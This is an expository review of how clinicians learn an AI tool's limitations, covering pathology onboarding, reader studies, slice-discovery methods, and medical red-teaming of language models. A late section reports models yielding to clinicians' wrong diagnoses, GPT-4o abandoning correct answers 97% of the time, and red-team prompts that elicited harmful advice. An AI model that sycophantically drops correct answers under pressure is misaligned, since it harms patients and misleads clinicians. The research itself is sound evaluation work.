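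Dutch specialists using the same company's software got different results. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), seeing the AI's output changed the grade group in 30 of 182 biopsy entries with tumour. Of those 30, 11 moved between groups 1 and 2, shifts the paper calls clinically relevant. The reference standard was the pathologist's unaided grade, so the study can't show whether the changes were improvements. Hospitals evidently differ in how often the AI moves a case between groups 1 and 2, and perhaps in how much that matters. Whoever maintains the advice needs to check current treatment practice as well as the model's error rates.

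### What the engineers knew

The engineers already knew some of what the pathologists wanted to know. Different people had built different parts of the model, and each had noticed some odd behaviour, but nobody kept a common list. Writing the onboarding materials therefore meant collecting these observations from across the team. Cai and colleagues suggest that teams note such oddities as they go along, which seems like little work compared with relabelling slides.

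The team then had to explain the tool's errors to pathologists. In the materials, they reminded users that the model works from visual patterns alone, which can explain its obvious errors, and warned that its predictions would look "blocky". They found that users needed one or two concrete examples of baffling errors before the general explanation stuck. Some users later said that this had helped, and one was glad to have known that the tool would sometimes highlight artefacts by mistake.

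The team also wrote a list of questions to help engineers on other projects produce onboarding materials, and tried it out on another team. An engineer answered the question about the model's inputs with "images and metadata", which is correct but useless to a doctor. The engineer didn't know how much more detail to give.

The team reworded the question from the doctor's side, asking which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model does not take in, and which inputs the model takes in that the user can't see. This time the engineer explained that the model had not learned from the progression of disease over time, and that doctor and model should see exactly the same thing on the page. The Singapore doctors found a limitation much like the first in their X-ray tool. The engineer already knew about the limitation, and documenting it took no new data or analysis.

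### Changing the model

Pathologists worried more about missed tumours than about false alarms, so the team retuned the model to put more weight on not missing patches of tumour. Cai and colleagues give no figures for either kind of error before and after the change.

Users also minded some grading errors more than others, because some grades influence treatment more. Several found it particularly alarming when a model reported pattern 5, the most severe, where it wasn't present. A standard accuracy score gives that mistake the same weight as any other. The case study describes no specific fix, although the new labels for forms of grade 5 cancer would have let the team investigate the problem.

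Some pathologists asked whether the model could focus on tissue they found difficult, such as artefacts and pre-cancerous changes. The researchers collected more data on those cases, added it to the training set, and retrained the model. This makes sense if the aim is for pathologists and the model to do better together, because an extra point of accuracy on easy slides does little to help a doctor who would have graded them correctly anyway.

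How much any of this improved the model is unknown. Cai and colleagues say that labelling subtypes helped, but they don't report separately how much the added subtype data contributed. The team also retuned the model and raised the share of difficult cases in the data, so a before-and-after figure could not have separated the effects. The plateau is also weak evidence that subtype labels helped, since more data of any kind might have got the model improving again. The case study is much better evidence of how a team came to look for these weaknesses than of what fixing them achieved.

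The team also discovered what users needed only after it had partly built the model, so it had to redo labelling, run extra evaluations and rethink the model's aims. Cai and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem, because a team needs a model to run realistic user tests but needs the results of those tests to design the model well.

Cai and colleagues propose writing some of the onboarding materials before the model exists. A team can first measure where general pathologists make mistakes. It can then show pathologists a mock introduction to a tool that would help with those cases, and use their reactions to decide what data to collect. The warning about visual patterns can come from an earlier project. Only the description of the new model's own strengths and weaknesses has to wait for the model. They also propose requiring onboarding materials early in development, like a design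 document, and having the whole team watch a user react to them.

### The reader study

The team gave the finished materials to the pathologists in a larger study of the tool, which Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*. Twenty general pathologists graded 240 biopsies, each from a different patient. Every pathologist read every biopsy twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. They switched conditions after every ten cases, and half of them first used the AI on the cases that the other half first read alone. This kept case difficulty and reader skill from favouring either condition. The reference standard was the majority opinion of specialists in urological pathology.

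Agreement with the specialists rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.3% with it, a gain of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9). This means each pathologist agreed with the specialists on about 13 more biopsies out of 240. On grade group 1 biopsies, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%, a gain of 6.2 points (2.7 to 9.8). With the AI, the pathologists also detected tumours better, worked faster, felt more confident and agreed more with one another.

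The improvement on group 1 biopsies is only weak evidence that the advice about overgrading worked, because it was barely larger than the improvement overall.

The study's design could not separate the effect of onboarding from the effect of the AI. All the pathologists went through the onboarding slides before they started, so even when they read biopsies without the AI, they had just learned that general pathologists tend to grade group 1 too high. One said afterwards that what stood out was "that I should try not to overdiagnose 3+4", which a doctor can do without AI. If onboarding also improved the unaided readings, the study slightly understates the combined effect of the tool and its onboarding.

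*Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), which studied a different system, found that pathologists graded better with AI even without extensive training or instructions. The paper suggests that a training phase might have improved their performance further, but it did not test this.

### Who remembered the advice

To look for an effect of onboarding, Cai and colleagues asked the pathologists afterwards what they had found memorable and how they had used it. Seventeen of the 20 responded. Nine mentioned the advice about groups 1 and 2, and many called it the most valuable part of the materials. The other eight did not mention it, even though the team had sent everyone a short summary every week of the eight-week study. The researchers then compared how accurately the two groups of pathologists had graded.

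| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine who recalled the advice | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The six-point difference between the groups with the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the two-point difference without it was not (p = 0.48). This pattern is encouraging, because a group that just happened to be better at grading should have been ahead in both conditions.

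Cai and colleagues say that the comparison can't establish a cause. Everyone received the same materials, so there was no comparison group without the advice. The pathologists were grouped by what they remembered, and people who remember instructions may differ in other ways, such as being more careful or more interested in the tool. They may also have been more willing to change their grades when the AI's grades differed from theirs. That would have raised their scores wherever the AI was more accurate than they were, regardless of what they had read beforehand. The groups' similar accuracy without the AI suggests similar grading skill, but it doesn't show that they were equally willing to accept the AI's grades.

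Cause and effect could also run the other way. The researchers asked about the advice only after the study, and a pathologist who had often reconsidered a case because of the AI had more reason to remember a sentence about doing so. Some of those who didn't mention the advice may have followed it anyway.

The numbers are also a little weaker than they look. Finding a significant difference in one condition but not in the other does not show that the two differences are unequal. Showing that would require comparing the gains, seven points against three, and Cai and colleagues report no such test. Even if remembering the advice caused the whole four-point gap, it would account for only about two points of the average five-point gain across all 17 pathologists. Most of the improvement would still have come from elsewhere, which could include other parts of the onboarding.

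The analysis compared accuracy over all the biopsies, but the advice applies only when a pathologist hesitates between groups 1 and 2. An accuracy gain only in those cases would be more convincing. Better still, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the pathologists a version of the slides without the advice.

The comments do show that onboarding influenced how some pathologists thought about cases. One said that when torn between 3+3 and 3+4, they went back to the onboarding information and used it to decide the final grade. Another said they might have been "more apt to ignore the model" without knowing how well it agreed with specialists. People's accounts of their own decisions aren't always reliable, but these are specific and match what the materials said.

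Forgetting seems to have been a problem. One participant found the material hard to absorb before seeing how the tools worked, and another regretted not rereading it after a couple of weeks. Some thought it helped to bookmark the summary in their browser. Cai and colleagues conclude that reminders should be part of the everyday workflow, so that users see the information when they need it. For this piece of advice, the software could show a reminder whenever the AI grades a biopsy as group 1, though it could not detect whether the pathologist was in doubt.

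## How a model's failure patterns are found

The biopsy team could not measure its model's performance on crushed tissue until experts had added subtype labels, and most developers also lack labels for most subgroups. Before releasing a tool, developers can look for failure patterns in two ways. They can ask doctors which cases might confuse the model, label those cases and measure how the model does on them, but this finds only the weaknesses that somebody thinks of. They can also have software group similar test cases and look for groups with high error rates. This can reveal a weakness that nobody suspected, but the software often describes it badly. Failure reports from routine care come only after release.

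### Testing the cases that doctors name

Doctors can name features that make cases hard for them, such as crushed tissue, and features they expect to cause model errors, such as a patient lying rotated in an X-ray. The developers then need a definition of each feature that two doctors would apply in the same way. The doctors should label the test cases without seeing the model's answers, because knowing that the model missed a tumour may make them quicker to call the slide crushed. The developers then only have to count the model's right and wrong answers in cases with and without the feature.

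Doctors can also use errors the model has already made to decide which subgroups to test. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, 14 radiologists described 26 breast cancers on which AI and human readers of mammograms had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Small cancers are therefore a subgroup worth testing, but the study can't show how often the AI misses them, because it covered only 26 cancers, all chosen because the AI and human readers disagreed.

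### Which subgroups are worth reporting

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for coverage and error ratio. W is the set of test cases the model gets wrong, C is the set it gets right, and G is the subgroup. The symbol ∩ denotes the cases two sets share, and vertical bars denote the number of cases in a set.

coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

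error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Suppose a model makes 200 errors, and 60 of them fall in a subgroup of 120 cases. The subgroup's coverage is 60/200, or 0.30. The model gets the other 60 cases in the subgroup right, so the error ratio is 60/60, or 1.0, and the model is wrong on half of the subgroup. An error ratio of r means an error rate of r/(1 + r), so a ratio of 0.5 means the model is wrong in one case out of three.

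Either measure can mislead without the other. A vague subgroup such as "difficult cases" might contain 150 of the 200 errors along with 650 right answers. Its coverage is 0.75, but its error ratio is only 0.23, so a doctor would learn little from a warning about it. A very narrow subgroup of ten cases with nine errors has an error ratio of 9 but a coverage of 0.045, so users would have to memorise many such warnings to avoid most errors.

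Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their cut-off. They suggest that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may justify a warning in medical diagnosis, and they recommend setting the threshold with the people it affects. Neither measure accounts for the clinician's skill.

Coverage also depends on the mix of cases in the test set. If developers add crushed slides so that they can measure them properly, crushed slides will make up a larger share of errors than they would in a clinic. Developers can correct for this by weighting each subgroup by how common it is in practice. The error ratio doesn't need this correction, as long as the added slides are typical crushed slides.

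### Small subgroups

Subgroups are often so small that chance has a large effect on the measured error rate. If a model makes six errors in 20 cases, its measured error rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. That range is compatible with both a mild weakness and performance no better than a coin toss. With 60 errors in 200 cases, the interval narrows to between 24% and 37%.

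The absence of errors in a small subgroup can be just as misleading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* lists 95 breast cancers, of which the AI missed eight. None of the eight was among the 15 cancers in dense breasts, but with so few cases, the confidence interval for the miss rate in dense breasts still reaches about 20%, more than twice the overall miss rate.

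Testing many subgroups makes false discoveries likely. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of every kind of case, and its developers test 20 separate subgroups of 20 cases each. The chance that at least one subgroup will show six or more errors is about one in five, and somebody will probably find a plausible explanation for it. A bad result in a small subgroup is therefore a reason to collect more cases of that kind and measure again before warning anyone.

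### Domino

Image datasets may not record the feature linked to a model's failures. Slice discovery methods automatically sort test cases into groups and look for groups where the model does badly. An influential early example is *Domino* (2022), by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues.

The first step turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar lists. Domino takes its embeddings from two networks trained on images paired with their captions or reports. One network embeds images and the other embeds text in the same space, so an X-ray ends up close to phrases that describe it.

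The second step sorts the cases into groups. Domino assumes that every case comes from one of a fixed number of hidden groups. Each group has a typical appearance, a typical true label and a typical answer from the model being tested. Domino then finds the groups that best fit the data, by making this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here i indexes the cases and j the groups, z is a case's embedding, y its true label and ŷ the model's answer. The number γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance. If γ is zero, Domino groups cases by appearance alone and mixes right answers with wrong ones. If γ is very large, it may put all missed pneumothoraces together, whatever the X-rays look like. At values in between, it finds missed pneumothoraces that resemble one another.

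The third step describes each group in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common diagnosis. For a group of missed pneumothoraces, this removes what all pneumothorax X-rays have in common and leaves what distinguishes the missed ones. Domino compares the result with thousands of candidate phrases and returns the best match. Domino needs no access to the model beyond its answers, so a hospital with enough labelled cases could run it on a product whose inner workings are secret.

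To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings with a known weak subgroup, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of these subgroups were rare in the training data, and some had many wrong labels. In others, the diagnosis usually came with a misleading cue, as pneumothorax does with chest drains. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, it ranked the right name first for 35% to 41% of subgroups, depending on the type of subgroup, and in its top ten for 49% to 57%.

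Domino did worse on misleading cues in photographs than a crude method that only sorts cases by true label and model answer. This is probably because a model that relies on a cue fails mostly where the cue is absent, so its errors are already close to the right subgroup. This may also be why a radiologist could spot the chest-drain problem just by looking through errors.

Domino missed nearly two thirds of the subgroups that Eyuboglu and colleagues had planted, so its failure to find weak spots in a model is only weak evidence that the model has none. The researchers warned that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

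### Reading the groups correctly

Many slice discovery methods produce only sets of images, and a person has to work out what each set has in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well 15 computer science students could do this for a model that recognised objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of up to 20 photographs with the model's errors marked. For each set, the student described where the model seemed to fail, for example on "broccoli on pizza".

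The researchers then found photographs that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these photographs than on photographs of the object in general. Of the descriptions for sets that Domino chose, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot, a rival method, and 35% for errors picked at random. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

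Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the photographs in a set obviously belonged together. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all the sets chosen by software. The software looks for errors, so it can pick an unrepresentative sample. If a model fails on 18 photographs of giraffes behind fences, the software may group those 18 and leave out 200 others that the model got right. A student would then reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that fences cause the errors.

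People also saw different things in the same photographs. Johnson and colleagues showed each set of photographs to three students. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the sets that software had chosen, and each gave a different one for 30%.

The study left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because too few photographs matched them, so it is least informative about rare subgroups. Radiologists looking at X-rays would know much better than these students which features matter, but an unrepresentative sample would mislead them too. Johnson and colleagues recommend looking for counter-evidence, which here means cases that fit the description but the model got right. A team that checks each description this way on new cases still has to label and count them, but for a much shorter list of features.

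### Patterns that software recovers unevenly

Language models can write descriptions, and Stringham and colleagues tested how good those descriptions are. They used exam and school questions because these come with labels that can serve as known failure patterns. MathCAMPS contains 4,900 maths problems labelled with 49 school curriculum standards, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions labelled by subject. The researchers counted any label with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as a known failure pattern.

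On MathCAMPS, the older model GPT-3.5-turbo had five known failure patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. On the health questions in MMLU, the known patterns were two subjects that covered 36.7% of its errors.

The researchers then tried four methods of recovering these patterns without the labels. The simplest, Direct, prompts GPT-4o to describe what all the wrong answers have in common. D5 also includes right answers for contrast. IntegrAI and mapper graphs first group the questions by their embeddings. Another language model scored how well the closest description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and the researchers averaged the scores. From their own reading, they judged that a description scoring 4 generally has enough detail, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead.

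| Method | GPT-4o, MathCAMPS (1 pattern) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS (5) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths (5) | GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | not given | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

The only scores above 4 are for the maths questions in MMLU, where every subject counted as a weakness, which may have made the patterns easier to describe. No method reached 4 on the health questions. Adding the model's written reasoning to the material helped in some settings and hurt in others, and on the health questions it lowered Direct's score from 3.50 to 2.17. The scores also measure only whether a method recovered the known patterns, so a method could invent several false ones without lowering its score, even though a clinician who received them as warnings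 would be worse off.

### When few errors remain

GPT-3.5-turbo had five known failure patterns on a set of maths problems. On the same problems, the stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. One warning is easier for users to remember than five, but this one would not apply to the other 88.8% of GPT-4o's errors.

The other errors may still follow a pattern that the curriculum labels did not capture at that threshold. A lower threshold or different features might have grouped these errors. Stringham and colleagues point out that very accurate models may need a lower threshold, because their failures are rare even where they are concentrated.

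Finding rare failures takes a lot of data. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of all cases, and on 20% of a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases. A test set of 1,000 cases would contain about ten from the subgroup, with about two errors, which no method could reliably tell from chance. To see 100 such cases, the developers would have to label 10,000 cases or ask doctors to collect them deliberately. Doctors' advice becomes more valuable as models improve, because developers can use it to decide where to collect data.

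As a model makes fewer real errors, mistakes in the reference standard also make up a larger share of its apparent errors. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a diagnostic system whose remaining errors were mostly confusions between similar conditions, such as appendicitis and diverticulitis. Physicians reviewed 181 of its cases without knowing the source of each diagnosis, and in 4.4% they judged the system's diagnosis valid even though it disagreed with the health record. Developers who count such cases as errors could warn doctors about cases that the model gets right.

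If the remaining errors really are scattered, no description will capture many of them. Clinicians then need a safeguard that works for any case, such as reading it themselves before they see the AI's answer.

### Errors that clinicians make too

Developers also need to know which errors clinicians and the model share, because a warning helps little where clinicians do no better than the model. They can find out by giving the same cases to clinicians and the model separately, then counting how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that hospitals do this on their own cases before adopting a language model, though nobody has yet tried the full procedure.

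Two recent studies contain the necessary counts. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared AI software with radiologists on mammograms of 454 women who had developed cancer in the other breast. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 40 written cases to 42 orthopaedic physicians and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the table, the 15 senior physicians are counted as right on a case if more than half of them diagnosed it correctly. The last row is an invented example from *Complementary Vulnerabilities*.

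| Comparison | Both right | Only AI right | Only clinicians right | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 454 cancers | 205 | 66 | 38 | 145 | 85 |
| Rare orthopaedic diseases, 40 cases | 23 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Invented example, 1,000 cases | 845 | 80 | 60 | 15 | 7.1 |

The last column is the product of the two error rates, which is how often clinicians and the model would both be wrong if their errors were unrelated. In the invented example, clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so the product is 0.71%. In every row, clinicians and the model are both wrong more often than the figure in the last column.

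On the mammograms, the AI missed 183 cancers, and radiologists had missed 145 of those too. Some may not have been visible on a mammogram, since doctors used ultrasound and other means to find the cancers that mammography missed. Telling a radiologist to look harder at the mammogram would do little for women with such cancers. In the orthopaedic study, most physicians were also wrong on all four of the cases the model got wrong, so "use your own judgement" would have been poor advice.

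Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) found something similar with newer models in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*. Their study, which came from the company behind one of the systems, had five AI systems and eight physicians diagnose 150 simulated primary-care patients. All five systems got the main diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every physician who saw the case. Only one or two physicians saw each case, and physicians were right 57% of the time, so if the errors were unrelated, we would expect this in two or three of the eight cases. These cases may simply have been hard, but when every system and physician disagrees with the reference diagnosis, it should be checked too.

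Even so, clinicians can catch many of a model's errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older language models on 2,133 written cases. An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis in about half of all cases, and in 30% to 38% of the cases where a given model had missed it. Five physicians together listed it in 55% to 65% of those missed cases. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models were, so a second model is a weaker check than a physician.

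These comparisons need many cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* suggests rejecting a tool unless a hospital can show that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as chance predicts. With the error rates in the invented example, a tool whose errors were unrelated to the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Even accuracy is hard to compare on small samples. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians answered 85.6% of 90 questions correctly and a panel of language models answered 94.4% correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

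Clinicians and models can also differ in the kind of error they make. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoned patients written by physicians, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The two models averaged 1.45 and 1.62 omissions per record, more than twice the physicians' 0.68, but invented facts about as often as the physicians did. A doctor who checks a model's record only for invented facts would miss the omissions, which are more common.

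### Failures that depend on what the clinician types

A language model's failure patterns can depend on what the clinician types as well as on the patient, whereas an image model receives the same X-ray whoever is using it. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that small changes in wording or missing context can change a model's diagnosis or treatment advice, and that ordinary benchmarks rarely measure this.

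Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background, red team models in small groups for about two hours. The groups typed things a well-meaning clinician might ask, without trying to trick the models, and reported answers that could harm a patient.

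They found 32 such prompts. In one, a participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a marked improvement. In another, the prompt told the model that it was a joint replacement surgeon, and the model recommended a knee replacement for a patient whose symptoms pointed to other problems, such as sciatica.

The organisers repeated all the prompts two to four months later, and many of the failures did not recur, sometimes even on the model that first produced them. A list of exact prompts therefore goes out of date quickly, but general categories, such as accepting a false premise or inventing a missing test result, should last longer. The participants reported only failures, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their results.

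Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, kept the appropriate answers as well as the inappropriate ones. Their 80 participants wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on four versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. Requests for treatment plans accounted for 24% of the inappropriate answers, but only because there were so many such requests. Their error ratio was 0.19, the lowest of any task, compared with 0.31 for checking facts. Both ratios are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the participants were trying to provoke errors.

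Newer versions also introduced new failures. For 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one later version did not. Developers therefore need to rerun the whole set after an update, including the prompts that earlier versions answered appropriately.

The people who write the prompts also need to know the specialty, because a failure on a question that no clinician would ask is not much use as a warning. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of studies that altered prompts or added misleading details to them, found that some of these studies relied on doctors from a different specialty.

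Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured one such failure in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each on 21 versions of eight language models. They gave the model the case alone, with an expert's notes that included the correct diagnosis, or with misleading notes that left it out, and always instructed it to do its own analysis.

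With the expert's notes, the rate at which models listed the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although some of that gain was just copying. With the misleading notes, the rate fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points with its reasoning switched off and by between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it on.

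Sorting a fixed set of test cases into subgroups can't reveal this weakness, because each case appears with only one version of the question. Lopez and colleagues found it by changing the clinician's notes while keeping the patient the same. It is also hard to warn clinicians about, because they know when they have typed their own diagnosis but not when that diagnosis is wrong.

Clinicians can ask the model first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a sentence saying the clinician was not confident. In the three models they tested, the sentence recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

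Models also differed in how they responded when a clinician disagreed with them. When the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also accepted valid corrections only about 27% of the time. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted the wrong diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for it (46%) than when the clinician simply asserted it (17%). Reasons had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepted the wrong diagnosis 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without. Clinicians using GPT-4o should therefore be suspicious when it switches to their diagnosis, and those using GPT-5 with reasoning should not assume it is right because it keeps its answer.

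## How a limitation is written down for users

After developers find and measure a failure pattern, someone has to describe it to the tool's users. Suppose an X-ray tool misses half of all pneumothoraces when the patient lies rotated and a fifth of them otherwise. In either position, it gives false alarms on 5% of patients who don't have a pneumothorax. These numbers are invented, though Fujifilm's software also did worse on rotated patients. A developer could describe the weakness in at least three ways.

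| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Metric | Sensitivity for pneumothorax: 50% on rotated images, 80% on others. Specificity: 95% on both. |
| General warning | Performance may be reduced on images of poor quality. |
| Instruction | If the patient lies rotated, a clear result does not rule out a pneumothorax, because the tool misses about half of them on these X-rays. Check the lung edges yourself. If you still suspect one, repeat the X-ray with the patient straight, or ask for a CT. |

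A general warning that performance may be "reduced" on "poor quality" images is true of almost any image-reading tool, so it gives a doctor no reason to treat one X-ray differently from the next. "Poor quality" could mean rotation, blur or bad exposure, and "reduced" could mean more misses or more false alarms.

The metric is precise, but the doctor has to turn it into a decision, and few doctors will do the arithmetic in the middle of a shift. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have a pneumothorax. On 100 rotated X-rays, the tool gives 86 clear results, and ten of them are wrong (12%). On 100 straight ones, it gives 80, and four are wrong (5%). Its positive results are right 71% of the time on rotated X-rays and 80% on straight ones. The doctor should therefore be much warier of a clear result when the patient is rotated, but only a little warier of a positive one.

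The instruction describes a case the doctor can recognise, the direction of the error and what to do next. The advice to pathologists about grade groups 1 and 2 took much the same form.

An instruction needs more evidence than the other two. The developer has to measure misses and false alarms separately and know that the suggested alternative is better. A general warning is the easiest of the three to write because it needs hardly any evidence.

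### Three criteria for a useful description

Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong introduced the term "behaviour description" in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They drew three criteria for a good description from earlier research.

A description of a limitation should be actionable, meaning that it helps users decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. For example, users might be told that an image-captioning system often describes mountain climbing as skiing. They would then know to doubt captions that mention skiing, and that the image probably shows mountain climbing if the caption is wrong.

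The description of a limitation should also be simple, so that people can interpret and remember it. This criterion comes partly from Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, where players learned simple error patterns best. It also comes from an experiment in which people who saw more of a model's inner workings became worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

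Finally, a description should be significant, meaning it covers a limitation that is common or has serious consequences. People who see warnings constantly start to ignore them (alert fatigue), so each minor warning makes the important ones less effective.

These criteria can conflict. The instruction about rotated patients is more actionable than the metric but several times longer. Keeping only significant descriptions leaves out true limitations, and users may assume the AI is reliable wherever they see no warning.

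### An experiment with reviews, satellites and birds

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions on 225 online workers, using three non-medical tasks. Each worker either judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorted satellite images into ten types of scene, or identified ten species of bird. For each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the same answers with behaviour descriptions. The researchers later excluded 16 people who had failed an attention check or scored below 10%.

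Each participant labelled 30 items. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, so the researchers could control how often it was wrong. It made one mistake on the 20 ordinary items. The other ten came from two weak subgroups of five, and it got three wrong in the first and four in the second. In the review task, the weak subgroups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the other two tasks, they were pairs that are easy to confuse, such as clouds and glaciers or two kinds of woodpecker.

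People in the description group saw a sentence beside each of these ten items and nothing beside the other 20. In the review task, the sentence gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review, such as 20%. In the tasks with ten possible answers, it could include how often the AI confused two named classes.

The table compares people who had the AI and the descriptions with people who had no AI.

| Task | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Compared with the AI's own accuracy (73%) |
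|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | About 14 points higher | 6 to 22 points | Lower |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | not given | Higher |
| Birds | About 8 points higher | 0 to 16 points | Higher |

Unaided people were 56% accurate on the reviews, barely better than guessing, and about 90% accurate on the satellite images. The bird task was the only one where people with the AI and the descriptions did better than both unaided people and the AI alone.

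The AI without descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task. The paper also found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people who had the descriptions and people who had only the AI's answers. The descriptions probably helped somewhat, but the experiment had about 25 people in each group, too few to show an effect on overall accuracy.

### Two ways that descriptions can help

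The researchers expected descriptions to help people correct the AI's errors in the weak subgroups. This clearly happened in only one of the six subgroups, the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, so they were accepting wrong answers on birds they could have told apart. People who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, because the warning prevented this over-reliance.

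Surprisingly, people who saw descriptions of the weak subgroups also tended to follow the AI more often on the other 20 items, where it was right 95% of the time. On ordinary reviews, people with only the AI's answers were about 14 points more accurate than people without AI, and people who also had descriptions were about 20 points more accurate. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that once people can assign the AI's errors to a few known categories, they see the rest of its answers as more dependable.

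They call this the more consistent of the two effects because it went in the same direction in all three tasks. It was also small, since the gap on ordinary reviews was between one and two reviews per person. The paper reports no significant difference between the two groups with AI on the ordinary items of any task.

The experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of the descriptions. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. They argue that this shouldn't affect the comparison because both groups with AI heard the same figure. But the descriptions explained most of the errors people noticed, while people without descriptions had only a reason to doubt the 90%. If they had heard the true figure, they might have trusted the AI more, and the gap between the groups might have been smaller.

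Extra reliance improves team accuracy only if the AI is reliable outside the described subgroups. In this experiment, those subgroups covered seven of the AI's eight errors (88%), compared with 46% in the thousand-case clinic. Developers also overlook failure patterns, and a doctor who has read about two weaknesses may be less alert to a third that nobody has found.

Descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A hospital that judged its warnings by a satisfaction survey could therefore miss a change in behaviour.

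### Where the descriptions did not help

On the satellite images, people could catch the AI's errors themselves. They could see that a glacier was not a cloud, so a warning added little. The warning may have helped at the start, since people given descriptions were more accurate at first than people given only the AI's answers, who had to learn the weak spots by experience. The same happened with the birds. A description could therefore help a new user even if an experienced one doesn't need it.

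For the reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference on either weak subgroup. Cabrera and colleagues think this is because people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite of its answer is right on 80%. Someone who reversed the AI on all ten flagged reviews and followed it on the other 20 would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, while people with descriptions averaged about 70%.

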